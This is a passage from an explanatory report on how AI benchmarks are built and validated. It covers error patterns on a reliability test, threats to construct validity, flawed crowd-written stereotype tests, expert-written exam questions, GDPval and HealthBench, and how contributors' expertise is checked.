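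The stricter measure requires all 16 answers in a family to be correct. A model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of the families if its mistakes were independent. The top models did considerably better, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. With 544 prompts and four attempts at each, an error rate of 3% means about 65 wrong answers. An average top model failed roughly 19 families, which works out to three or four wrong answers out of 16 in each, so the models could evidently do these tasks, but not reliably.

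People would find this measure hard too. Someone who made careless mistakes on a random 1% of the prompts would complete about 85% of the families without an error, roughly the same share as the top models. The comparison is only rough, because people asked the same question four times would probably remember their answer. Still, a score of 85.8% does not by itself show that models are less reliable than people.

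Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although about 58% of the prompts include an image. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that 31% of the wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. The format of a question can therefore make it hard for a model even when a child could answer it.

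*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The benchmark does not seem to favor its maker, but the filter may have affected the ranking. The filter used two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, Google's and Anthropic's models will make mistakes more often on prompts chosen this way. The effect may be small, since a prompt could pass the filter after a single mistake by any of the five models.

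Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with $50,000 in prizes and a deadline of 15 December. Rojas reports that winning entries should help shape later versions. HLE's organizers also offered money to find what models cannot do, but they offered it to specialists, while Google's contest is open to anyone who can spot a model's mistake.

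### Difficulty for people and for models

Questions that are hard for models are also, to some extent, hard for people. The questions that crowd workers wrote to fool UnifiedQA lowered human accuracy by 3.3 points, and expert feedback in the trial by Nangia and colleagues lowered it by about as much. A subtle distinction between two options, or wording that leaves the answer in doubt, can make a question harder for both. At its release, HLE was hard for models and for people without the relevant training.

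At the extremes, however, people and models differ in which questions they find hard. In *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 theoretical physics problems (98%), many of which would take an expert about a day. The top models were about as accurate on single attempts at counting mugs and naming colors. The conditions differed, since GPT-6 Astra could search the web and run code, and the physics problems had no images to misread. Even so, a person judging the difficulty of these tasks would have expected a much wider gap between the two scores.

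Question writers cannot rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict what models will get wrong. A model may complete in minutes a derivation that takes a specialist an afternoon, yet fail a crowd worker's question about a picture of a crowded shelf. Benchmark makers therefore have to test the questions on models, and test them again as models improve. Specialists are most useful for questions that are also hard for people, because when a model's answer differs from the answer key, few others can tell which is right.

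## Whether the questions measure what they are meant to measure

A question can be hard for models, have a correct answer key and contain no surface clues, yet still be a poor measure of the ability it is meant to test. Researchers cannot directly observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning, which social scientists call a construct, so they infer it from answers. The inference can fail because the questions leave out part of the ability, or because the score also depends on something else.

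### Two threats to validity

AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn that AIME problems would therefore not predict how well a model does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models. When AIME is used as a test of mathematics in general, it omits part of what it is meant to measure, a problem education researchers call construct underrepresentation.

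Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something other than the ability being tested. For example, some benchmarks require answers in JSON, a strict notation that programs use to exchange data. A model that solves a problem but omits a bracket may get no credit, so the score partly measures formatting. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured answers of this kind.

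What counts as irrelevant depends on how a benchmark's makers define the ability they want to measure. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, requires arithmetic. A multiplication error should count against a model if the benchmark is meant to measure success at school mathematics, but not if it is meant to measure reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 37, which the scoring program then calculates.

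*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, analyzed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It used a version of item response theory that can estimate several abilities at once, and found two main ones, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning. BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes, is usually grouped with safety benchmarks, but its scores followed general reasoning much more closely. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong because it relies on a stereotype about old people or because it loses track of who did what.

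Researchers can look for such problems by comparing benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity) and differ from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two mathematics benchmarks correlate with mathematical ability at 0.9 and 0.8 and share nothing else, their scores should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If a reading benchmark correlates just as strongly with both of them, all three probably measure something more general than mathematics.

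By this standard, it is hard to show that expert-written science questions measure scientific knowledge in particular. Ai2 analyzed 16 benchmarks, including GPQA, MATH and MMLU-Pro, and found no separate main ability for science. But ten of the 16 were safety tests, and a collection with more science might have produced a different result.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers deal with these threats. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. They narrowed these to 2,189 by searching for papers that mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then to 522 using a small OpenAI model. Finally, 29 experts in the two fields read the 522 papers and kept 445.

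Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was supposed to measure. But 47.8% of these definitions were contested, often because the ability was something like "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. So only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition.

The table shows where the items came from. The shares add up to more than 100% because about two thirds of the benchmarks used more than one source.

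| Source of items | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| New items written by hand | 43.3% |
| Existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Human exams and other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Language models | 31.2% |

Handwritten items can come from specialists, crowd workers or the researchers themselves, so the figure for handwritten items does not show how common expert authorship is. Easily obtained data made up all of the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Of the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of validity, and only 16.0% reported statistical tests or the uncertainty of their scores.

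The review's figures are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without going through a conference.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the ability precisely and state which parts of it the benchmark does not cover.
- Measure only that ability, for example by testing formatting separately.
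- Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
- When reusing old questions, explain their weaknesses and any changes.
- Check whether models have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions private.
- Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
- Study the wrong answers to see whether they come from a lack of the ability.
- Explain why the score is evidence of the ability and how it relates to real use.

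None of these is about who should write the questions, but someone must know a field to define the abilities it requires and to judge whether a set of items represents them.

Experts can also disagree about how a task should be defined. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) distinguish disputes over what a task is from disputes over how well a benchmark measures it. They asked 46 people who work on language technology, most of them academic researchers, how clearly the field defines various tasks. On a scale from 1 to 6, machine translation averaged 5.26 and natural language inference, the task behind SNLI, only 3.93. MultiNLI's creators thought that inference should involve many genres of text, whereas SNLI uses photo captions. Two specialists may therefore disagree about whether an item is valid even if neither has made a mistake.

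A benchmark with weak validity can still be useful. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. A test that ranks models in the right order can help developers even if nobody can say exactly what it measures, but it is less helpful to a hospital that wants to know whether a model can do a particular job.

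### Crowd-written tests of stereotypes

Some of the clearest failures of validity are in tests of whether language models reproduce stereotypes. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined four of these tests in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. Crowd workers wrote the material for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and researchers wrote WinoBias and Winogender.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs contain pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. They test which sentence a model assigns a higher probability to, and their makers assumed that an unbiased model would prefer the stereotype about half the time. The title of the paper "Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" refers to a StereoSet item that begins with someone saying they really like Norwegian salmon. In one possible next sentence, an exchange student becomes the star of the school's art shows, and in the other, the star of its football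 team. StereoSet labels this a test of racial stereotypes. But Norwegian is a nationality, the opening sentence is about salmon, and it is unclear what a model's preference for art over football would show about race.

Four of the researchers labeled samples of about 100 pairs from each dataset, and all 120 templates in Winogender. They list 22 kinds of flaw, in three groups:

- Unclear ideas of what a stereotype is. One CrowS-Pairs item compares a Scottish horse with an American horse, although neither group of horses oppresses the other. A StereoSet item asks whether a civil servant is a bureaucrat or a beekeeper at heart.
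- Basic faults of wording and control, such as spelling mistakes, or two sentences that differ in several ways at once.
- Comparisons that fail to isolate a stereotype. In one pair, Vince is either poor or rich, "so he had very little money". A model will prefer "poor" because the other version makes no sense.

The table shows the share of pairs with none of these flaws, and the share with no flaws or only basic faults of wording and control.

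| Test | Writers | No flaws | No flaws or only basic faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, one sentence | Crowd workers | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, two sentences | Crowd workers | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Crowd workers | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | Researchers | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias, grammar is enough | Researchers | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | Researchers | 58% | 59% |

The first column applies a strict standard, since a single typing error was enough to put a pair in the flawed group. The second column is more damaging, because at least 90% of the crowd-written pairs had more serious problems that correcting the language would not have fixed.

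Still, the comparison is unfair to the crowd workers. The researchers' tests, WinoBias and Winogender, deal only with gender and occupations, and they test whether a model links "he" or "she" to the right person in a sentence. Crowd workers had to write about race, religion, nationality and other subjects, for which it is harder to make two sentences comparable. The test designers also decided what to ask the crowd workers for, and Blodgett and colleagues found no clear account of what counted as a stereotype, so a worker who wrote about Scottish horses may have followed the instructions.

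The narrower tests are better controlled but cover less. For example, a model could do well on Winogender and still repeat stereotypes about religion. Blodgett and colleagues recognize that crowd workers cover a wider range of stereotypes and language than researchers would think of. They suggest involving specialists and people who have experienced harmful language, especially in deciding which groups and ideas a test should cover.

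### Obscure facts in expert-written tests

When a prize depends on finding a question that models cannot answer, specialists are tempted to choose an obscure fact because that is easier than posing a typical problem from their own work. One example is the question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) about how many tendons attach to a hummingbird's bone. It requires real anatomical knowledge, but few biologists need that number, and those who do can look it up or dissect a bird.

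Some of these questions are closer to trick questions. FutureHouse, which audited HLE's biology and chemistry answers, pointed to one about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms, each lasting about a millisecond. Chemists expect it to be a solid rather than a gas at room temperature. A chemist who missed the trick and answered "radon" would probably be just as good at research.

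HLE's model filter adds to the problem. Suppose a biologist has 1,000 questions in a year of research, and current models can answer 950 of them. If the biologist submits them all, the filter keeps only the 50 that the models can't answer. A model that scores zero on those 50 could still have helped with 95% of the year's questions. Later models may learn to answer the 50 without becoming much more useful. The low score is accurate for the selected questions, but it is a poor measure of how well the model answers biology questions in general.

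Phan and colleagues write that a high score on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions with verifiable answers, but would not by itself show that a model could do research independently or had "artificial general intelligence". The test consists of structured academic problems, so it leaves out open-ended research and creative problem-solving. Scientists also have to decide which problems are worth studying, design experiments and notice when results look wrong, and none of these tasks has a short answer that a program can compare with a key.

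Models may rank in roughly the same order on obscure questions as on more typical ones, if the same general ability helps with both. Specialist authorship is not enough to establish this, so researchers would have to test it by comparing models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam with their success in actual research.

### Exams whose writers all know the subject

Everyone who writes medical school exams knows the subject, so these exams offer a way to separate subject knowledge from skill at writing questions. In *The Quality of In-house Medical School Examinations*, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2002) had reviewers rate 555 questions from basic science exams at three American medical schools. Scores ranged from 1, for a question that tested only recall and had technical flaws, to 5, for one that described a clinical or laboratory case, required reasoning and had no such flaws.

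Teachers without formal training in question writing wrote 463 of the questions, whose scores averaged 2.03. Writers trained by the National Board of Medical Examiners, the organization behind the US medical licensing exams, wrote the other 92, which averaged 4.24. The gap is about two and a half times the typical spread of scores within each group. It should have been much smaller if subject knowledge were enough to write good questions.

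Training probably does not explain all of the gap. Teachers were not randomly assigned to training, and those who worked with the board may already have been better or more interested writers. The scale also rewarded the kind of question the board teaches people to write. A clear question that tests recall of an important fact could not get the top score.

In *Use of a committee review process*, the average rating of exam questions also rose, from 2.51 to 3.59 on a similar five-point scale, after a school introduced guidelines and had a committee review the questions. In *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality*, the share of flawed exam questions fell from 67% in 2009 to 36% in 2010 and 21% in 2011. Other changes over those years may have contributed, but both studies suggest that subject experts can learn to write better questions.

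Without such help, flaws are common. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (2016) reports that only 28.8% of 1,925 exam questions written by 50 faculty members had no flaws. Of the multiple-choice questions, 29.4% had awkward stems, 22.9% had implausible wrong options, and 15.4% had grammar that gave a clue to the answer. Subject experts, like crowd workers, can therefore leave surface clues.

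Most of these findings concern how questions look to reviewers. Downing's *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students* (2005) examined how flawed questions affect exam results. Three raters, who didn't know how students had performed, sorted the questions from four medical school exams into standard and flawed. Depending on the exam, 36% to 65% of the questions were flawed. The flawed questions were up to 15 percentage points harder than standard questions on the same material.

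Across the four exams, 646 students (53%) would have passed on the standard questions alone, but only 575 (47%) on the flawed ones. The difference of 71 students is 11% of those who passed on the standard questions. Downing regards this difference as construct-irrelevant variance, because confusing wording affected a score meant to reflect medical knowledge.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The median difference in pass rates was 3.5 points, but the differences ranged from −1 to 35. If these are the figures for the four exams, only one can have had a difference of more than eight points. The standard and flawed questions also differed in content, which may explain some of the gap in pass rates. A stronger experiment would give students the same questions with and without the flaws.

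The flaws had little effect on the tests' reliability, a measure of how consistently a test ranks the people who take it, so a statistical check of reliability would not have revealed the problem. If some students are always better at decoding awkward questions, a test can measure that skill consistently too. A benchmark can have the same weakness even if its rankings stay the same from one run to the next.

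### Reading questions from teachers

Teachers have another kind of expertise: they know what a student should take away from a text. *Linguistic Appropriateness and Pedagogic Usefulness of Reading Comprehension Questions* (Horbach, Aldabe and colleagues, 2020) compared questions about genes and the brain from several sources. The English questions came from SQuAD's crowd workers, teachers writing for the educational video site TED-Ed, and students on the learning site Khan Academy. Three biology teachers wrote 152 questions in Basque, and trainee teachers wrote 95 in German.

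Judges with experience in language technology and teaching first decided whether a question was understandable, clear and answerable. If it was, they judged whether it was central to the topic and whether they would use it in class. The TED-Ed and Basque questions, both written by teachers, were most often judged central and usable. The Khan Academy questions did worse than SQuAD's in many categories, partly because students had posted them informally on a message board.

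SQuAD's weakness shows in a question that asks how many brain areas the visual processing network of primates has. The passage gives the number, 30, in a single sentence, so a student can find it without understanding what the network does. Horbach and colleagues were surprised that many of the teachers' questions were also of this kind.

The evidence in favor of teachers is weak. The judges rated only 64 human-written questions in English, and the other sets differed in language and text as well as writers. Agreement on whether to use a question was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.03 for the English questions, including machine-written ones, and below zero for the Basque and German ones. The judges agreed more often on whether an English question was central (81% of the time), but they answered "yes" so often that kappa was still only 0.16.

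A question that is useful in class may not be valid in a benchmark. A teacher may ask an easy question to start a discussion or to check that everyone has read the text, but the same question would be of little use for comparing two strong models.

### Work that professionals actually do

If exam questions are a poor guide to professional ability, one alternative is to test models on the work itself. OpenAI did this in 2025 with GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Each task has a request, often with files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a finished product such as a report or slides. A typical task takes a professional several hours.

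Other professionals reviewed each task at least three times, and the writers revised it in response. One reviewer from the same occupation checked whether a colleague could complete the task with the information provided. Reviewers rated the tasks 4.43 out of 5 on average for how well they represented the occupation. However, most reviewers came from the same group that had written the tasks.

Professional work rarely has a single right answer, so GDPval has no answer key. Experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own GPT-5 scored lower, so there is no sign that the test favored its maker. The models are all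 from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

The graders often disagreed. A verdict counted as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues defined the agreement between two verdicts, H₁ and H₂, as

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

The expert graders agreed with each other 71% of the time on average. Two graders choosing between the products at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. It agreed with them less when judging work by strong OpenAI models, and models are known to favor their own work.

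Careful graders can still disagree, as two lawyers may reasonably prefer different drafts of a contract. Averaging over three products per model for each task, and three graders for each product, cancels out some individual differences, but not a preference that most graders share, such as one for attractive slides. Graders may also have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

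It is hard to decide whether a benchmark should count presentation. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. A prompt that told it to check its files removed the squares and, together with changes to its tools, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Its understanding of accounting or law had presumably not changed, so the original score was too low as a measure of professional knowledge. Counting the squares was still fair if the score was meant to measure whether the work could be sent to a client.

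GDPval also leaves out much professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes physical work, the use of specialized commercial software, communication with other people, and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge. The published tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 tasks (14%) that a US government database lists for these occupations, but they cover 26 of the 41 broad types of work activity (63%).

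Another objection is that the requests explain too much, since in many jobs finding out what the client needs is much of the work. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. However, experts judged that 89% of the original requests were about as clear and detailed as real ones, so the requests may give models an unrealistic advantage only in some kinds of work.

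A model's win rate also doesn't measure how serious its failures are. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing products judged about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. Many others were good enough to use. Both kinds count equally as losses, although an employer would treat them very differently.

### Health conversations and physicians' criteria

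HealthBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, uses expert judgment at an earlier stage. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries helped create it. It contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health worker. Physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten per conversation, for judging the model's response.

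Written criteria set out the standard before anyone sees an answer, so readers can point to any criterion they think is wrong. That is harder to do with a GDPval grader's overall preference. But a list can omit a serious mistake that its author did not foresee. A response can also score well by mentioning everything on the list while burying the important advice. Physicians may also disagree about the criteria, especially if they practice in countries with different medicines and guidelines.

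The conversations are less authentic than the criteria. OpenAI generated some of them artificially, and others came from people who were trying to make models fail. OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty. As with HLE, this makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but it makes the average score a poor measure of how a model would handle patients' everyday questions.

The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) criticizes relying on average scores. The leading models had doubled their averages within a year, but their performance fell by a third when judged by the worst case, and they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. These results are more than a year old, but a newer model with a much higher average could have the same weakness. If ten criteria counted equally, a response could score 90% while failing to tell a patient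 with chest pain to call an ambulance. A separate score for emergencies would reveal this failure, but hiring more physicians to write criteria for the same average might not.

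## How expertise is required and verified

Researchers who hire experts to write benchmark questions have to decide who counts as an expert and check that applicants qualify. The standard varies widely. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark covering 285 graduate subfields, defined experts as people who had a PhD or were studying for one. Its "crowd-sourcing annotators" were undergraduates and master's students at leading Chinese universities, who probably know far more about their subjects than most Mechanical Turk workers do. *ExpertQA* (2023), a set of questions from specialists in many fields, recruited its 484 experts on Prolific, a platform that other researchers use to find ordinary study participants. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a study of how well models understand whole books, the experts were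 three postgraduate students of language technology.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The easiest evidence to obtain is a person's record on a work platform. Nangia and colleagues, for example, screened their crowd workers by number of approved tasks and approval rating. Such a record shows that earlier clients accepted the person's work, and screening by it keeps out many careless workers. But most of the approved tasks may have been simple, such as labelling photos, and clients who approve everything without reading it raise everyone's rating. The record also belongs to an account, so anyone who buys or borrows the account gets the record too.

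An entry test measures what people can do if they take it alone. Nangia and colleagues required prospective validators to answer at least three of five reading questions correctly, and 60% of the 200 people who tried passed. A test this short lets in many weak candidates. Someone who gets half of such questions right has a 50% chance of passing, and someone who guesses among four options has about a 10% chance. With five accounts, the guesser has a 42% chance of passing at least once. The researchers therefore kept testing workers during the task. Experts had already answered 10% of the task's questions, and the researchers revoked access for seven workers who got fewer than half of these right.

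Language models have made unsupervised tests much less useful. A model that can answer 95% of GPQA's diamond questions will probably pass most graduate-level entry tests, so an applicant who does well on a test at home may have used one. Cheating is harder in a supervised exam or in a conversation where the applicant has to explain an answer.

In a work sample, applicants do a small amount of the real job and qualified people grade it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, required both an exam in the applicant's subject and a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. A work sample can reveal skill at writing questions, which a degree does not cover. But graders usually see only a little of each person's work. In the trial by Nangia and colleagues, experts read at least four questions per worker in each round. A writer whose questions are sound 70% of the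 time has a 24% chance of writing four sound ones in a row, and a writer whose questions are sound 90% of the time has only a 66% chance. Applicants can also get help from another person or a model.

A degree shows that a university once examined its holder on a broad subject, and a doctorate adds deep knowledge of one narrow topic. Rules that accept current doctoral students, as *SuperGPQA*'s did, treat a student in the first month of a PhD like one about to finish. Anyone can claim a degree on a form. Universities can confirm or deny the claim, but asking them takes time, especially when applicants come from many countries (*ExpertQA* had participants from 26).

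An institutional affiliation is easier to check, for example on a staff page or by sending a message to a university email address. But it is weaker evidence of expertise, since administrators and first-year students have university addresses too. Phan and colleagues recorded the name and affiliation of everyone who submitted a question to HLE, to keep contributors accountable, but they do not describe checking either. The published list of contributors gives no institution for many names, and Phan and colleagues note that many other contributors chose to remain anonymous.

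Professional licences are among the best evidence of identity and training, because in many countries the authority that issues them keeps a public register. But a licence only certifies that someone is fit to practise, and a new doctor's may look the same as a leading surgeon's. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a project on the safety of medical language models, had 160 physicians from 14 specialties review questions and answers. Its supplement describes them all as independent practitioners or staff physicians, yet 47% were residents in their first or second year, 43% were more experienced residents, and only 10% were chief medical officers. Residents are junior doctors, usually still training in a specialty. They may be able to spot a wrong drug dose, but a reader who sees only "160 physicians" will probably imagine a more senior group.

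Years of practice measure how long someone has done a kind of work, but not how good they are at it or how varied the work was. Both *ExpertQA* and *Xpertbench* required three years of practice. Applicants can exaggerate their experience on a résumé, and an employer may confirm the dates without confirming what the person did.

Colleagues often know things that certificates don't record, such as whose calculations other people trust. *Xpertbench* recruited some of its experts through peer referrals, and others through direct applications and outside companies. But people tend to recommend friends and former students, who may share their misconceptions and so be poor checks on their work.

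### The rules of particular benchmarks

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI required task writers to have at least four years in the occupation and a strong résumé showing recognition, promotion and management responsibilities. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of them to write tasks. The management requirement probably excluded some very good practitioners, since an excellent engineer may never have wanted to manage anyone.

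OpenAI published the names of at least some of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench. Becker's, in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, lists 13 who work for American health systems, along with their employers. Anyone can look up these physicians, so a false claim about their qualifications would be easier to expose than one by an anonymous contributor. But readers cannot tell from a name which questions the person worked on.

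Epoch AI relied more on mathematicians' judgment of one another's work. For a 2025 symposium on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it asked each participant to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. Participants would strengthen the problems with colleagues in the closest research areas, and judges would assess problems in their own fields. Epoch AI also runs a separate collection of unsolved problems, described in its *About FrontierMath*. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board decides whether they are interesting enough.

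The table compares these rules. The last column covers only the checks that the makers describe in their accounts of recruitment and review.

| Project and group | Requirement | Check described |
|---|---|---|
| Nangia and colleagues, crowd writers | 98% approval and 1,000 approved tasks, plus a tutorial for the two feedback groups | Graders scored samples, and about 20% of the 150 who finished the tutorial reached the last round |
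| *ExpertQA*, experts | Formal education in the field and three years' work in it | None |
| *SuperGPQA*, experts | A PhD or current doctoral study | None |
| HLE, question writers | Name and institutional affiliation | None of identity, but models and reviewers tested each question |
| HLE, reviewers | A graduate degree in their field | None of the degree, but organizers chose second-round reviewers by the quality of their earlier reviews |
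| *Xpertbench*, experts | Three years' practice | Subject exam and trial task |
| GDPval, professionals | Four years in the occupation and a strong résumé | Video interview, background check and quiz |
| HealthBench, physicians | Being a physician | Published names that outsiders can look up |
| FrontierMath symposium, mathematicians | A problem from their own research | Judges in the same field assess the problem |
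| FrontierMath: Open Problems, proposers | Being a working mathematician | An editorial board reviews the problem |

A check may have taken place even if the paper doesn't mention it. For example, a recruiter may have looked at diplomas. But readers can credit only the checks that are reported, and most of the "none" entries in the table are for degrees, which applicants can easily claim falsely.

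Among the projects that described their checks, OpenAI checked contributors before any work began, while Epoch AI and HLE's organizers mostly checked the questions. Checking a question is safer if the reviewer can solve it. HLE's reviewers often could not, or did not have to, since the guidelines excused them from verifying solutions that would take more than five minutes. The organizers did tell reviewers to mark a question "unsure" if the person submitting it seemed suspicious, so they evidently expected some contributors to misrepresent themselves.

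### Matching people to questions

Even a genuine credential may be in the wrong subject. A polymer chemist may have last studied enzymes as an undergraduate, and could miss a mistake in an enzyme question that a biochemist would see at once. Both have doctorates in chemistry, so a rule that requires only the degree doesn't distinguish between them.

The more subjects a benchmark covers, the harder it is to find a qualified person for every question. *SuperGPQA* reports just over 80 expert annotators for its 285 subfields. If each specialized in one subfield, about 200 subfields had no specialist, and few could have had two to check each other. The experts could search the web without restriction while reviewing, and they reported spending more than 30 minutes on each question. Both would help them with neighboring subjects. But the time estimate comes from interviews after the work, and people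 may overestimate how long they spent on a task they were supposed to do carefully.

HLE's reviewers chose questions from their own domains, but a domain can be very broad, and the guidelines allowed them to review questions whose answers they didn't know enough to judge. A historian of modern France could therefore review a question about the Hittites and comment usefully on its wording, but would be unlikely to notice a wrong date.

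Patwardhan and colleagues matched people more narrowly for GDPval, requiring experience in the particular occupation and sector, as a US government database defines them. Each occupation had at least five experts. But a single occupation contains several specialties. One of GDPval's lawyers specialized in technology and intellectual property, and such a lawyer might not notice errors in a divorce settlement.

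*PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with patient records, bases its tasks on real e-consults, in which one doctor sends a written question about a patient to a specialist. A board-certified specialist had therefore already written the medical answer, and the 11 clinicians who reviewed the benchmark did not have to invent or replace it. They checked that the task and its scoring matched what the specialist had written, that the reasoning still made sense, and that nobody had introduced a danger to patients while adapting the case.

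Eight of the 11 reviewers worked only in internal medicine, and the others included one cardiologist and one psychiatrist. The reviewers compare the task with the specialist's original answer, which makes good use of general medical knowledge. An internist can see that a scoring rule omits a blood test the specialist asked for, even if the internist would not have thought of ordering it. However, reviewers could miss a mistake in the specialist's answer because they are using that answer as the reference.

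HealthBench shows how hard it can be to study matching after the fact. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, HealthBench's conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Its 262 physicians average about ten per specialty, but only about one for every five combinations of specialty and language. Some doctors speak several languages, so the coverage may be better than this suggests.

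Testing whether physicians agree more often on cases in their own specialty requires knowing each physician's specialty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) had no self-reported specialties, so it inferred them from the cases each physician had received, and it warns that this measure may be noisy. Its statistical model left 81.8% of the variation unexplained. Because no physician had judged the same case twice, the study could not determine how much of this came from lasting differences between physicians and how much from the same physician judging differently on different days.

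### Does seniority matter?

Medical benchmarks often report their experts' ranks, which allows a rough test of whether senior experts judge differently from junior ones. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical cases, two groups of physicians assessed the same 2,750 AI models' answers on 30 criteria each, such as whether the answer mentioned a necessary follow-up. Each group therefore made 82,500 decisions. The first group had 80 residents and 10 attending physicians, who are more senior. The second had 39 attending physicians and six people of still higher rank.

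The junior group judged that the answers met 51.0% of the criteria, and the senior group 54.3%. Agreement between the groups averaged 0.77 in macro-F1, where identical verdicts score 1 and verdicts decided by coin toss score about 0.5.

This does not show that rank caused the remaining disagreement, because two groups of attending physicians might have disagreed just as often. Agreement also depended on the answers being judged. The same two groups had an agreement of 0.84 for the model whose answers were easiest to judge and 0.71 for the model whose answers were hardest. Disagreement was more common when an answer was broadly sensible but left something unstated, such as when a patient should go to an emergency department. Making the criterion more precise might help more with such answers than having a more senior doctor judge them.

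A review stage labelled "senior" can also include reviewers of mixed seniority. For *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark of AI-generated questions based on clinical cases, 239 licensed physicians checked the questions in two phases. Attending physicians assessed each question, then senior physicians reviewed the assessments. Chief and associate chief physicians made up 26.3% of the first team and only 38.2% of the second.

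### Language models behind the answers

Checking who someone is does not establish that the person did the work. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West repeated an older Mechanical Turk task in which workers summarized medical abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a program they trained to recognize machine-written text.

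Summarizing is unusually easy to hand over to a model, so crowd workers may have used models less often at the time to write questions about a passage. Models have since become much better and more people use them, so the 2023 estimate is a poor guide to current behavior and could be too high or too low. Specialists with a deadline may be just as tempted to ask a model for drafts, and they will be better than crowd workers at making the drafts look original.

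Some use of AI by question writers is harmless. A writer whose English is weak may ask a model to correct the grammar, and volunteers who wrote riddles for *CulturalRiddles* reported using AI to brainstorm. Use becomes a problem when the model supplies the knowledge that the researchers thought they were buying from a person. The questions may then be easier for models, as Gill and colleagues found with model-written reading questions, and they will cover material that models have already learned.

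Wrong answers copied from websites can also pass verification. *SuperGPQA* reports that several leading models often repeated both the wrong answers and the faulty reasoning on certain exercise websites, probably because they had learned from those sites. A writer who takes a question and its answer from such a site and checks them with a chatbot may therefore have a wrong answer confirmed, and submit the question with more confidence. If the benchmark's makers then use similar models to look for errors, those models may miss the error too, because the website, the chatbot and the makers' models are not independent sources.

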